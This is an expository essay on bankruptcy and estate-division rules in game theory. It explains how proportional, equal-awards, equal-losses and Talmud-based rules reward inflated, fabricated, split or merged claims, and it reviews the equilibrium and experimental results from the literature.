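# Inflated claims in negotiated divisions: incentives, remedies and the comparison with threats

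## Dividing by claims, and how a claim can be falsified

A claims problem arises when several parties have claims on something too small to satisfy them all. The textbook case is a bankrupt firm whose debts exceed its assets. Heirs face the same problem when a will leaves them more than the estate contains, and so do governments that divide the carbon emissions allowed under a cap. Most theorists take the claims as given and ask which division would be fair. In practice, claimants usually supply the figures themselves, and a claimant who expects a larger claim to bring a larger share has a reason to exaggerate.

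Exaggerating a claim and threatening the other parties are two familiar ways to get a larger share in a division without contributing anything to it. Both can be profitable, and how profitable depends on the rule that turns claims and threats into shares.

### The claims problem

The mathematical treatment goes back to game theorist Barry O'Neill's *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, a 1980 discussion paper that became a journal article in 1982. According to Thomson's survey of the field, *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014), O'Neill collected disputes from antiquity and the Middle Ages and the solutions people proposed at the time, then wrote a model general enough to cover them all.

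In the model, $n$ claimants share a fixed amount $E$, called the estate. Each claimant $i$ has a claim $c_i$, and the claims add up to at least $E$. A division gives each claimant an award that is not negative and does not exceed their claim, and the awards add up to exactly $E$. A rule is a function that picks one such division for every possible estate and list of claims.

This model has no quantity for what a party is truly owed, which is needed to define a false claim. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) adds one by giving each claimant an entitlement $c_i^*$ as well as a claim $c_i$. The true part of the claim is the smaller of $c_i$ and $c_i^*$, and the false part is any amount above $c_i^*$. The rule receives only their sum, $c_i$.

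### Four rules

Suppose a bankrupt firm has an estate of 100 and owes 80 to A and 40 to B. Honest claims total 120, so A and B must absorb a shortfall of 20 between them.

The proportional rule, which Thomson traces to Aristotle, pays every claimant the same fraction of its claim:

$$x_i = \frac{c_i}{c_1 + \dots + c_n}\,E$$

Here the fraction is 100/120, so A receives 66.7 and B receives 33.3. Zumer and colleagues describe this as the rule most widely used in practice. In the experiments that Thomson reviews, people tend to favour something close to it for a failed firm's investors, but move towards more equal payments for pensioners whose fund can no longer pay the pensions it promised.

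The equal-awards rule (constrained equal awards, in the literature) pays everyone the same amount, except that nobody receives more than their claim:

$$x_i = \min(c_i, \lambda)$$

The number $\lambda$ is whatever makes the awards add up to $E$. One can find it by imagining the money arriving a little at a time. A and B share it equally until each has 40. B then has its whole claim, so the last 20 goes to A. A ends up with 60 and B with 40.

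The equal-losses rule (constrained equal losses) runs the same idea on the shortfall. Everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody ends up below zero:

$$x_i = \max(c_i - \lambda, 0)$$

Each party bears 10 of the shortfall of 20, which leaves A with 70 and B with 30. Both rules appear in the writings of Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist and philosopher. Small claimants do better under equal awards, and large claimants do better under equal losses.

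The contested-garment rule applies only to two claimants and takes its name from a dispute over a garment in the Talmud, the central compilation of Jewish law. Economists also call it concede-and-divide, and the reasoning behind that name, as Calo-Blanco (2026) sets it out in *The exclusion dilation operator for bilateral claims problems*, starts from what each party does not ask for. By claiming 80 of the 100, A concedes 20 to B. By claiming 40, B concedes 60 to A. That leaves 20 in dispute, and each party takes half of it, so A ends with 70 and B with 30. As a formula, with $j$ standing for the other party:

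$$x_i = \frac{E + \min(c_i, E) - \min(c_j, E)}{2}$$

This gives the same answer as equal losses because the amount in dispute equals the shortfall as long as neither party claims more than the whole estate, and both rules split that amount equally. The rules differ once someone claims more than the estate, because the contested-garment formula treats any such claim as a claim to exactly $E$, while equal losses sets no ceiling. The two-party case is also relevant to larger groups. Calo-Blanco notes that five rules for such groups, including the one that game theorists derive from the Talmud's rulings on estates, all reduce to concede-and-divide when only two claimants remain.

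### What a false claim earns

Now suppose B claims 100, although B's entitlement is still 40. The table shows this case and a few neighbouring ones, with A's award listed before B's in each cell.

| Claims of A and B | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Contested garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 (both honest) | 66.7 / 33.3 | 60 / 40 | 70 / 30 | 70 / 30 |
| 80 and 50 | 61.5 / 38.5 | 50 / 50 | 65 / 35 | 65 / 35 |
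| 80 and 100 | 44.4 / 55.6 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 |
| 80 and 200 | 28.6 / 71.4 | 50 / 50 | 0 / 100 | 40 / 60 |
| 100 and 40 | 71.4 / 28.6 | 60 / 40 | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |
| 100 and 100 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |

By claiming 100 when it is owed 40, B receives more than 40 under all four rules. Everything B gains comes out of A's award, and A, who claimed truthfully, recovers at most 50 of the 80 it is owed.

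Which rule is worst depends on the size of the lie. If B exaggerates by only 10, equal awards is the most generous of the four, because it pays the extra 10 in full. But it pays nothing for any further exaggeration, since B has then reached the common amount $\lambda$. Under equal losses every extra unit that B claims brings in half a unit, and this goes on until B has the entire estate, which happens at a claim of 180. The contested-garment rule also pays half a unit for each unit, and stops when the claim reaches 100. The proportional rule falls in between and has no sharp stopping point. The calculus in Zumer and colleagues gives the return on one more unit of B's claim as

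$$\frac{E \cdot c_A}{(c_A + c_B)^2}$$

which is about 0.56 when B claims 40 and about 0.25 when B claims 100. Lying goes on paying, at a falling rate.

A court can prevent the most extreme results by refusing to hear any claim larger than the estate, as Zumer and colleagues assume, but this does not stop false claims below that limit. Under this rule, the row with a claim of 200 becomes the row with a claim of 100, so B can no longer take everything under equal losses but still takes 60.

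A can also exaggerate. If A raises its claim from 80 to 100 while B stays honest, A gains under three of the rules and gets nothing extra under equal awards. Albizuri, Dietzenbacher and Zarzuelo (2019), in *Bargaining with Independence of Higher or Irrelevant Claims*, prove that equal awards is the only rule that divides the whole estate, treats equal claims equally, and never lets a smaller claimant's award depend on how large a bigger claim is. Equal awards therefore fully protects a small creditor against exaggeration by a bigger one. It does not protect a big creditor from a small one in the same way, so A loses when B raises its claim from 40 to 50.

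In the last row both parties claim everything. All four rules then give 50 each, and the difference between a debt of 80 and a debt of 40 has vanished from the result. Compared with the honest division, A has lost between 10 and 20, depending on the rule, and B has gained it. (Whether self-interested claimants end up in that position when nobody can check them is a matter of equilibrium, and under fairly general conditions they do.)

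### Why fair rules reward exaggeration

The common cause is a property that Thomson calls claims monotonicity: if a claimant's claim goes up and nothing else changes, its award does not go down. All four rules have this property. It is hard to object to, since a creditor who lent more should not recover less for having done so. But a rule responds the same way whether a claim is larger because the debt is larger or because the claimant lied. Zumer and colleagues describe an "inherent tension between fairness and incentives", which arises here because the response to larger claims that makes the rule fair also rewards lying.

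Giving up monotonicity would not prevent false claims. If larger claims sometimes brought smaller awards, honest creditors owed large sums would have a reason to understate their claims. Non-monotone rules can also reward inflated claims. Suppose A truthfully claims the whole estate of 100 and B is entitled to nothing. If B is honest, B gets nothing, since no award may exceed the claim behind it. If B also claims 100, any rule that treats equal claims equally must give B 50. Every such rule therefore rewards at least one very large lie.

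Inflating a claim can pay off even when the estate covers every entitlement. Suppose the entitlements are 30 and 40 and the estate is still 100. Meeting both leaves 30 to spare, so B can claim 70 and receive all of it. Zumer and colleagues set such cases aside because every rule meets claims in full when there is enough to go round, and so gives the same reward for claiming the surplus. The rules differ in how they divide the estate when claims exceed it.

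The model so far does not include audits, perjury laws or damage to reputation, any of which could make an honest claim the better choice. The formulas measure the gain from lying, which these deterrents would have to outweigh.

### Inflating, fabricating, splitting and merging

The simplest way to falsify a claim is to inflate it by claiming more than one is entitled to. If B is owed 40 but claims 100, then 40 of the claim is true and 60 is false.

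A fabricated claim is one where the claimant is entitled to nothing. The rule treats it like any other claim. An outsider to whom the firm owes nothing, and who claims 100 alongside A's 80, receives what B received for the same claim: 55.6, 50, 60 or 60, depending on the rule. An inflater can point to a real debt and needs to mislead only about its size, whereas a fabricator has to invent the relationship itself. That may make fabrication easier to catch in a single case, but it also means that the number of possible fabricators, unlike the number of real creditors, has no natural limit.

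Splitting and merging change the number of claimants but not the total claimed. A creditor splits its claim by dividing it among several people who claim separately, and a group merges by pooling its claims and sending one representative. O'Neill had already noticed that claimants could gain in these ways. A rule is splitting-proof if no party gains by dividing its claim, and merging-proof if no group gains by pooling. The equal awards rule, for instance, is not splitting-proof, because a large creditor that appears as several small ones collects the common amount several times.

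These manoeuvres are hard to police because every sum claimed can be accurate, in which case an auditor who compares each claim with the underlying debt will find no discrepancy. Any false statement concerns who the claimants are, and sometimes there is none, because creditors can legally sell or pool debts. Splitting can also amount to fabrication when the extra claimants exist only on paper.

### Claims in bargaining

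In the cases so far, a rule determined the division. When the parties bargain instead, nobody has to apply a rule, and either side can walk away. The standard model of bargaining, which John Nash published in 1950, doesn't include claims, only the set $S$ of payoffs the parties could reach together and a disagreement point $d$, which lists what each party gets if they don't agree.

Chun and Thomson (1992), in *Bargaining problems with claims*, added a second reference point to the bargaining problem, the claims point $c$, which lists what each party claims. It lies outside $S$ because the parties cannot all have what they claim. Albizuri and colleagues read it as a record of earlier commitments that the parties can no longer honour in full. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2008), in *Alternative Characterizations of the Proportional Solution for Nonconvex Bargaining Problems with Claims*, give a looser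 example, in which claims are expectations that people have formed from experience or from watching similar contracts. Such expectations have no written record, so a false one would be harder to expose than a false claim about a debt.

Chun and Thomson's proportional solution draws a straight line from $d$ to $c$ and stops at the last point that is still feasible:

$$x = d + t\,(c - d), \quad \text{with } t \text{ as large as feasibility allows}$$

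Each party thus gets the same fraction $t$ of the distance between its disagreement payoff and its claim. If $d$ is zero for both and the parties are dividing a sum of money, this is the proportional rule, with $t$ equal to 100/120 in the honest version of the example. Suppose instead that B could secure 20 without an agreement, and A nothing. The line then runs from (0, 20) to (80, 40) and leaves the feasible set at $t = 0.8$, so A gets 64 and B gets 36. If B then claims 100, the line tilts towards B. Although $t$ drops to 0.5, B's payoff rises to 60, while A's falls to 40.

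When the parties are bargaining over something other than a sum of money, one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. Albizuri and colleagues give an example in which the best attainable payoffs lie on straight lines from (0, 2) to (4, 1) and from (4, 1) to (6, 0). Both parties get zero if they disagree, and their claims are 2 and 4. The proportional solution gives them 0.89 and 1.78. If the first party doubles its claim to 4, each gets 1.6, so the liar gains 0.71 and the honest party loses only 0.18. The payoffs are utilities, which the theory does not allow us to add across people, so the larger total does not show that the lie is an improvement.

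Albizuri and colleagues also restate a result first proved by Chun and Thomson, that the solution is the only one that leaves no joint gain unused, treats identically placed parties alike, does not depend on the units in which each party's payoff is measured, and never makes anyone worse off when the feasible set grows. None of these four conditions limits what a party can gain by raising its own claim. Equal losses and equal awards also have counterparts in bargaining. The counterpart of equal awards maximises the product of the payoffs while letting nobody exceed their claim. In the numerical case above, it gives the first party its full claim of 2, and would give it 4 if it claimed 4. Claiming more than 4 would gain it nothing further, which is the same pattern equal awards showed with the estate.

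An inflated claim moves $c$ and leaves $d$ unchanged, while a threat moves $d$, at the other end of the line. The threatening party commits itself to harming the other if the other does not concede, which lowers the other's payoff at $d$. Under some bargaining rules, this gets the threatening party a better deal.

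## When no claim can be checked: the estate game

The gains from lying in the earlier table mostly assume that the other party stays honest. If nobody can check a claim, the other party can lie too, and each has to allow for that when choosing a claim. *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems* (Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus, 2012) models this as a game. Each party claims any amount up to a common limit, and a division rule known in advance turns the claims into awards. If the claims add up to less than the estate, each party receives what it claimed.

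A Nash equilibrium of this game is a list of claims at which no party could get more by changing its own claim alone. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in which the parties do not randomise divides the estate equally if the rule meets three conditions. It must be efficient, meaning it hands out the whole estate whenever the claims add up to at least that much. It must treat equal claims equally. It must also preserve the order of awards, so that a party with a larger claim never gets less than a party with a smaller one. The proportional, equal-awards, equal-losses and contested-garment rules all meet these conditions, so they lead to the same division even though they differ in how much a party gains by inflating its claim.

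### Why two parties get half each

As in the earlier example, the estate is 100, and A is entitled to 80 and B to 40. Here, each can claim any amount up to 100.

Suppose B claims the limit, 100. If A also claims 100, equal treatment gives them 50 each. If A claims less, order preservation gives B at least as much as A, and efficiency makes the two awards add up to 100, so B gets at least 50. Each player can therefore guarantee at least 50 by claiming 100, whatever the other does.

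A pair of claims that leaves one party with less than 50 then can't be an equilibrium, because that party would do better by claiming 100. So in equilibrium both get at least 50, and since there is only 100 to share, both get exactly 50. Both claiming 100 is such an equilibrium, because neither can gain by claiming less: under order preservation, the party with the smaller claim gets at most 50.

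The same result holds with more parties. Whoever claims the limit gets an award at least as large as anyone else's, and so at least the average. This guarantee holds whatever the others claim, so randomising doesn't help either. The one exception is when the limit is below the equal share. Zumer and colleagues note, in restating the result, that each party then gets the limit. For example, if two parties divide 100 and may claim no more than 30 each, each receives 30 and 40 is left over.

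Every equilibrium gives the same division, but the claims can differ. Under the proportional rule, claiming more always increases a claimant's award, so everyone claims the limit. Under equal awards, any two claims of 50 or more form an equilibrium. For example, A can truthfully claim 80 while B claims 50, and A still gets 50.

### A second theorem, and where it fails

Ashlagi and colleagues also ask what happens if claims monotonicity replaces order preservation. Claims monotonicity means that a party never lowers its own award by claiming more, whereas order preservation compares the party with the others. Every equilibrium is still an equal division when there are two or three parties, but equilibria with unequal divisions can appear when there are four or more.

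A constructed example shows how. Four parties share 100, and each may claim either 50 or 100. The awards depend on how many of them claim 100:

| Parties claiming 100 | Award for a claim of 100 | Award for a claim of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | – |

The rule always hands out exactly 100 and treats equal claims equally. It is also monotone, since the award never falls from the right-hand column of any row to the middle column of the row below. Suppose two parties claim 100 and get 20 each, while the other two claim 50 and get 30 each. A party that lowers its claim from 100 to 50 still gets 20, and one that raises its claim from 50 to 100 still gets 30. Nobody can gain by changing its claim, so this unequal division is an equilibrium. The rule can be extended to every claim between 0 and 100 without breaking any of the three conditions.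 With three parties and the same two options, no such rule has an unequal equilibrium, because a party with less than a third could always claim 100 and get at least a third.

The example works because a party can change the others' awards without changing its own. If one of the parties on 30 raises its claim to 100, it still gets 30, but the two parties on 20 go up to 30 and the remaining party drops from 30 to 10. Economists call a rule that allows this "bossy". Ashlagi and colleagues show that adding non-bossiness to efficiency, equal treatment and monotonicity brings back equal division for any number of parties.

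With two parties, every rule meets the condition, because the total is fixed and one award can't change without the other. It is less clear whether the condition is a reasonable requirement for larger groups. Thomson (2014), in *Non-bossiness*, reviews the usual justifications and finds most of them weak. One is that the condition guards against collusion. In the example, the two parties on 20 could pay one of the parties on 30 to raise its claim, and that party would lose nothing by doing so. Thomson replies that anyone worried about collusion should require more than non-bossiness, and concludes that the condition's main merit is as a technical aid in proofs.

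A creditor would be right not to make much of the four-party failure, because the rule in the table sometimes pays smaller claims more than larger ones. None of the standard rules does this, so the first theorem is the one that matters for them.

### What happens to the entitlements

The proof does not depend on A being entitled to 80 and B to 40. Each party cares only about the money it receives, which depends only on the two claims. If B were entitled to 80 and A to 40, the game would be the same.

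The entitlements don't affect the outcome here because all the equilibria give the same division. If the equilibria gave different divisions, the parties might settle on the one that reflects what they are owed. An outsider who sees two claims of 100 also can't work out who lent more. Ashlagi and colleagues conclude that, where claims are hard to test, "the conflict will escalate to the highest possible level".

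The party with the larger entitlement loses by this, as A did in the last row of the earlier table. The choice of rule also no longer affects the division. A legislature that adopted equal losses to favour large creditors would get the same result as one that adopted equal awards to favour small ones.

The larger creditor loses its advantage because the parties can choose the size of their claims, as a related game shows. *Non-Cooperative Solutions for Claims Problems* (Atlamaz, Berden and colleagues, 2008) extends O'Neill's original claim game, in which each party's total claim is fixed at its entitlement and the party chooses only which parts of the estate to claim. A has to claim 80 of the 100 units and B has to claim 40. Both would like to avoid overlap, since they would have to share any part they both claimed, but an overlap of 20 is unavoidable. A gets 60 units to itself and half the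 overlap, which makes 70, and B gets 30. These are the only equilibrium payoffs, and they match the contested-garment division under honest claims. *Claim games for estate division problems* (Peters, Schröder and Vermeulen, 2013) finds that many different ways of sharing the contested parts lead to the same set of equilibrium payoffs, provided that no entitlement exceeds the estate and the estate is more than half of the total entitlements. So the choice of rule can stop mattering in this game too, but the larger creditor keeps its advantage.

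### Is equal division harmless?

The outcome has some merits. Nothing is wasted, everyone can foresee the result, and the lies deceive nobody because everyone expects them. An arbitrator with no evidence about who was owed what might well choose equal shares anyway.

This is a good defence when the entitlements are close together. If A and B were owed 62 and 58, honest claims would give A between 50 and 52 under the four rules, so equal division would cost A at most 2. But the further apart the entitlements are, the more money equal division moves from the party owed more to the party owed less.

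The defence also assumes that every claimant is a real creditor. The estate is divided equally among claimants, and if no claim can be checked, nothing stops outsiders from filing one. Suppose eight people to whom the firm owes nothing also file claims of 100. Each of the ten claimants now receives 10, so A and B recover 20 between them and the outsiders take the other 80.

Finally, the game assumes that the estate stays the same size however much the parties claim. Real disputes can use up part of what the parties are dividing, for instance through delay, and inflated claims then leave less for everyone.

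### When excess claims destroy part of the estate

The extreme case is the divide-the-dollar game, a version of a bargaining game that Nash published in 1953. Each player demands a share of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, everyone gets what they demanded; otherwise, everyone gets nothing. Every way of splitting the whole dollar is an equilibrium, because if any player asked for a cent more, everyone would get nothing. The game of Ashlagi and colleagues is the opposite extreme, in which excess claims don't reduce the amount the players divide.

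In between, suppose that each unit of excess claims destroys $\alpha$ units of the estate, and that the proportional rule divides what is left. Measure everything as a fraction of the estate and write $T$ for the total claimed. When $T$ is above 1 and something remains, party $i$ receives

$$\frac{c_i}{T}\,\bigl(1 - \alpha(T-1)\bigr) = (1+\alpha)\,\frac{c_i}{T} - \alpha c_i$$

A party that raises its claim gets a larger fraction of a smaller estate, and the others bear part of the loss. Suppose three parties each claim 33.3 out of 100, with $\alpha = 1$. If one raises its claim to 43.3, the estate falls to 90. That party gets 35.5, and the other two get 27.3 each. All three have the same incentive, so they all overclaim.

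If there are more than $1+\alpha$ parties, and $\alpha$ is not so small that everyone simply claims the whole estate, the fraction of the estate that survives in equilibrium is

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{n}$$

which shrinks towards zero as the number of parties grows. For $\alpha = 1$ and an estate of 100, leaving aside equilibria in which the claims wipe out the whole estate, the figures are:

| Parties | Each claims (proportional) | Estate left | Each receives (proportional) | Each receives (equal awards) |
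|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 44.4 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The last column shows the result if the equal-awards rule divides the remainder. The three parties again start by claiming 33.3 each, and one raises its claim to 43.3. The estate falls to 90 as before, but now everyone gets 30, including the party that raised its claim, so that party no longer gains by overclaiming. In equilibrium each party claims exactly an equal share and receives it, whatever the number of parties and however small the penalty. The equal-awards rule thus prevents the waste, but it doesn't restore the entitlements, since a party owed 80 and a party owed 5 would both claim 33.3.

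A harsher penalty can also stop the waste under the proportional rule, but it must increase with the number of parties. With ten parties, every unit of excess must destroy at least nine units of the estate. Above the minimum penalty there are again many equilibria, some of which reflect entitlements. With two parties and $\alpha = 2$, A can claim 66.7 and B 33.3, which is the honest proportional division, and neither gains by asking for more. But claims of 33.3 for A and 66.7 for B are also an equilibrium. To reach the honest division, the parties would need some shared idea of what each ought to get.

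### An experiment with fixed claims

People do seem to have such an idea when they know the claims. Herrero, Moreno-Ternero and Ponti (2009), in *On the Adjudication of Conflicting Claims*, put 300 students at the University of Alicante into groups of three and assigned them claims of 49, 46 and 5 on an estate of 20. Each student then chose one of three rules, and each had a different favourite:

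| Claim | Equal awards | Proportional | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 11.5 |
| 46 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The experimenters wanted the students to feel like creditors, so they gave them money at the start and took away the difference between each student's claim and award in every round.

Three of the four procedures gave one member of the group the power to force their favourite rule on the others. Students quickly saw this, and the expected rule decided the outcome in 96 to 98 percent of cases. The fourth procedure, a majority vote, gave no one that power. A student received the award under their chosen rule only if it got more votes than any other. Otherwise they got no award and paid a small fine. Agreement on any of the three rules was an equilibrium, so the payoffs alone did not favour one over another.

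The students agreed on the proportional rule and almost never on either of the others. In sessions where they heard a story about a bankrupt bank, the share of groups that reached the proportional division rose from 55 percent in the first ten rounds to 89 percent in the last ten. In sessions where they saw only tables of payoffs, it rose from 28 to 66 percent. Even students with the claim of 5 came to accept the proportional rule, although it paid them 1 and equal awards would have paid them 5.

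One reason may be that the proportional rule was a natural compromise, because it was the middle claimant's first choice and the second choice of the other two. Herrero and colleagues point out that they used only this one set of claims, so they cannot rule this out. But the same compromise was available in the sessions without a story, where agreement was much less common, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Herrero and colleagues also asked 164 other students to arbitrate six imagined cases with the same numbers. The proportional rule came first in all six, with support ranging from 46 percent when the claimants were charities and similar organisations to 89 percent when they were bank depositors.

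Actual bargaining may turn out differently. Herrero and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Gächter and Riedl, in which pairs negotiated freely over a division. Questionnaire respondents in that study also preferred proportional division, but the negotiators' agreements were closer to equal awards.

The Alicante students chose rules and never stated a claim, so the experiment does not test whether people exaggerate when they can, or whether they would still favour the proportional rule if they suspected each other of exaggerating. Under that rule, the student with the claim of 5 would have had good reason to exaggerate, since claiming 49 would have raised the award from 1 to 6.8. If all three had been free to claim anything up to the estate of 20, each would have received 6.7 in equilibrium, which is more than the smallest claimant was owed.

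## Splitting one claim among several claimants, or merging several into one

In the estate game, each party chose how much to claim, and the number of parties stayed fixed. A creditor who must claim the true amount may still be able to choose how many claimants present it. A bank can transfer part of a debt to its subsidiaries, as de Frutos notes in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (1999), and a married couple can present themselves as one creditor.

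As before, a party is owed 80 from an estate of 100, and the only other creditor is owed 40. The table shows the total paid on the 80 when it is one claim and when it is split into two claims of 40.

| Form of the 80 | Equal awards | Equal losses | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim of 80 | 60 | 70 | 66.7 |
| Two claims of 40 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Under equal awards, the party gains 6.7 by splitting. Under equal losses, it would lose 3.3 by splitting, but two separate creditors owed 40 each would gain 3.3 by merging. The proportional rule pays 66.7 either way.

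Under equal awards, a party gains by splitting its claim in two because it collects the common amount twice. Under equal losses, two creditors can gain by merging. If three separate creditors lose 6.7 each, two of them lose 13.3 together, but after those two merge, they lose 10 and the third creditor also loses 10.

Under equal awards, a party that splits its claim of 80 into four claims of 20 recovers all of it and leaves the other creditor with 20. The other creditor can respond by splitting too, and this continues until both reach the smallest claim the court accepts. If that is 1, the court must process 120 claims instead of two and pays 0.83 on each, so the parties get 66.7 and 33.3. Enough splitting on both sides therefore turns equal awards into the proportional rule.

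Merging under equal losses is harsher on whoever stays outside. If ten creditors are owed 12 each, they receive 10 each. If nine of them merge, the group receives 98 and the tenth receives 2.

### Why only the proportional rule resists both moves

O'Neill proved in 1982 that the proportional rule is the only splitting-proof and merging-proof rule that treats equal claims equally, ignores claimants with a claim of zero and is continuous at one or more points. De Frutos showed that these extra conditions are unnecessary. If awards are never negative and always add up to the estate, only the proportional rule is immune to both splitting and merging.

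The table contains the main idea of the proof. Any rule that is immune to both moves and treats equal claims equally must award 33.3 to each of three claims of 40. A single claim of 80 must then receive exactly 66.7, because its holder would gain by splitting it if it received less, and two holders of 40 would gain by merging if it received more. The same reasoning covers any claim whose share of the total is a ratio of whole numbers, such as two thirds or five ninths. The other creditors' claims don't have to be equal, since those creditors could merge and split again into equal pieces without changing their combined award. De Frutos squeezes each remaining claim between a slightly smaller and a slightly larger claim that the argument covers.

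Immunity implies equal treatment, because a creditor who splits its claim can choose the names of the new claimants. De Frutos imagines a rule that gives the whole estate to the claimant with the lowest number. If the claimants are numbers 2, 3 and 4, number 3 gets nothing. But it can transfer half its claim to a new claimant called number 1, which then collects everything.

The central step only splits a claim into identical pieces. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena, 2022) builds on this. It shows that immunity to merging and splitting by claimants with identical claims is enough to characterise the proportional rule when all claims are positive rational numbers, and that adding either claims monotonicity or continuity extends the result to all claims. A court that worried only about identical claimants would therefore have no more freedom in choosing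 a rule than one that worried about merging and splitting by any claimants.

More rules are available if only merging or only splitting has to be prevented. De Frutos considers rules that respond continuously, treat equal claims equally and are consistent, meaning that if some claimants leave with their awards, the rule gives the others the same amounts as before when it divides what remains. Under any such rule, an award is a function of the claim and of one number common to all claimants, like the $\lambda$ of equal awards. The rule is merging-proof exactly when that function is concave in the claim, so that each further unit of a claim adds no more to the award than the unit before, and splitting-proof exactly when it is convex, so that each further unit adds no less. Only the proportional rule is both, because its function is a straight line.

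Merging-proof rules of this kind tend towards equal awards, and splitting-proof ones towards equal losses. A legislature that wants to favour small creditors therefore has to watch for large creditors posing as several small ones, while one that wants to favour large creditors has to watch for small ones banding together. How much this matters depends on whether the law lets claimants split or merge. De Frutos points out that under an income tax a married couple can choose to file jointly, but a single taxpayer can't file as two people, so a tax rule may only need to resist merging.

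### The Talmud rule switches sides

Under the rule that game theorists derive from the Talmud's rulings on estates, creditors can gain by splitting claims when the estate is small and by merging them when it is large. The rule divides small estates along the lines of equal awards and large ones along the lines of equal losses, switching when the estate is half of the total claims. De Frutos illustrates this with claims of 100, 200, 300 and 400. If the estate is 400, the largest creditor receives 125, but gets 175 by splitting its claim into two of 200. If the estate is 700, the two smallest creditors receive 166.7 between them, but get 200 by merging their claims.

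The Talmud rule belongs to a family of rules that differ in when they switch from equal awards to equal losses. A parameter between 0 and 1 sets the switching point. Setting it to 0 gives equal losses, one half gives the Talmud rule and 1 gives equal awards. As Zumer and colleagues report, Moreno-Ternero (2007) found that a rule in this family is merging-proof when the ratio of the estate to total claims is below the parameter, and splitting-proof when it is above. When the two are equal, the rule is both, and it coincides with the proportional rule, paying every claimant the same fraction of its claim.

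Creditors who must file before the estate is valued may struggle to decide whether to split or merge their claims, because the choice that gains money at one estate value can lose it at another. This uncertainty offers little protection, since creditors often have a fair idea of how badly a firm has failed and can influence the ratio of the estate to total claims by inflating their own.

### Transfers within a group

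Creditors can also shift claims among themselves without changing the number of claims. Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, give an example with claims of 1, 3 and 3 on an estate of 6. The equal awards rule pays 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor receives 2. The first two creditors now receive 4 in total instead of 3.5, so a suitable side payment leaves both better off, at the third creditor's expense.

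A rule is reallocation-proof if no group can raise its total by transferring claims among its members. Any rule that is both splitting-proof and merging-proof is also reallocation-proof, because a group can carry out any transfer by merging its claims and then splitting them differently. The reverse does not hold. Ju and colleagues show that, with at least three claimants, every reallocation-proof rule gives each claimant the sum of two amounts. One may depend on who the claimant is but not on its individual claim, and the other is additive in the claim, which under a mild condition means proportional to it.

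Only the proportional rule prevents creditors from gaining by transferring claims among themselves while also handing out exactly the estate, paying nothing on a claim of zero and never making a negative award. This holds even if the rule only has to prevent gains from transfers between two creditors. A court that could detect large conspiracies but not private deals between pairs would therefore still have to use the proportional rule to prevent gains from those deals.

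For income redistribution, the same approach leads to a flat tax. Suppose no group can gain by shifting income among its members, nobody gains by giving income away, and nobody ends up with a negative amount. Then everyone must face the same tax rate, though lump-sum transfers may differ from person to person.

Equal division is also reallocation-proof when the list of claimants is fixed, because the awards don't depend on the claims. But anyone who can add a name to the list can manipulate the division.

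### When the creditors owe each other money

The theorems above concern a single bankrupt firm. When several firms default together and some owe money to others, a merger can also affect what the merging firms collect from third parties. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2023) point out in *Remarks on solidarity in bankruptcy problems when agents merge or split* that firms may then gain by merging even if every defaulting firm uses a merging-proof rule.

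A rule that pays proportionally as long as no claim exceeds 10, and switches to equal awards when one does, has been proved merging-proof. Suppose firms P, Q, R and S have claims of 10, 6, 5 and 3 on an estate of 12. The rule pays them 5, 3, 2.5 and 1.5. If Q and R merge, their joint claim is 11, so the rule switches to equal awards. P and the merged firm now receive 4.5 each, and S receives its full claim of 3. The merged firm receives 1 less than the 5.5 that Q and R received separately.

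Suppose that S is also bankrupt, has no other assets and owes 10 to Q, its only creditor, so everything S receives goes to Q. Before the merger, Q and R together collect 7, including 1.5 that comes through S. After the merger, the combined firm collects 7.5, because S now receives 3 and passes it on. The extra 0.5 comes from P, which had no part in the merger.

A stronger condition closes this gap by requiring that a merger never reduces the awards of claimants outside it. Calleja and colleagues report that if every rule used in a network meets this condition, no group of firms can gain by merging. They also prove that a rule that resists merging already meets the stronger condition if it has a property called solidarity. Under solidarity, when new claimants arrive, the awards of all existing claimants move in the same direction, whether or not the estate changes too. Equal awards and the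 proportional rule both have this property, so their resistance to merging carries over to networks.

### Immunity to splitting does not stop inflation

All these results assume that a group's total claim stays fixed. Under the proportional rule, a creditor who inflates a claim from 40 to 100 gains just as much by filing five claims of 20 as by filing one of 100. The proportional rule is the only one that resists both splitting and merging, but it awards more for every extra unit claimed, so no rule can resist splitting, merging and inflation together.

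Exaggerating and splitting can also reinforce each other. Under equal awards, a large creditor gains nothing by exaggerating unless it can also split its claim. If the party owed 80 doubles its claim to 160 and files it whole against a claim of 40, it still receives 60. If it files four claims of 40, it receives 80, and if it files eight claims of 20, it receives 88.9. A court that uses the proportional rule can concentrate on whether the amounts are true, but under equal awards or equal losses it also has to find out which claimants belong together.

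### False names

On the internet, it is often hard to find out whether several names belong to one person. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, studied auctions in which one bidder can bid under several e-mail addresses. They call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding truthfully under a single name, whatever the others do. This condition is stronger than splitting-proofness because a bidder can choose a different bid for each name, and the bids need not add up to a true total. Applied to claims, the condition would also require that no claimant benefit from inflating a claim, so the proportional rule fails it.

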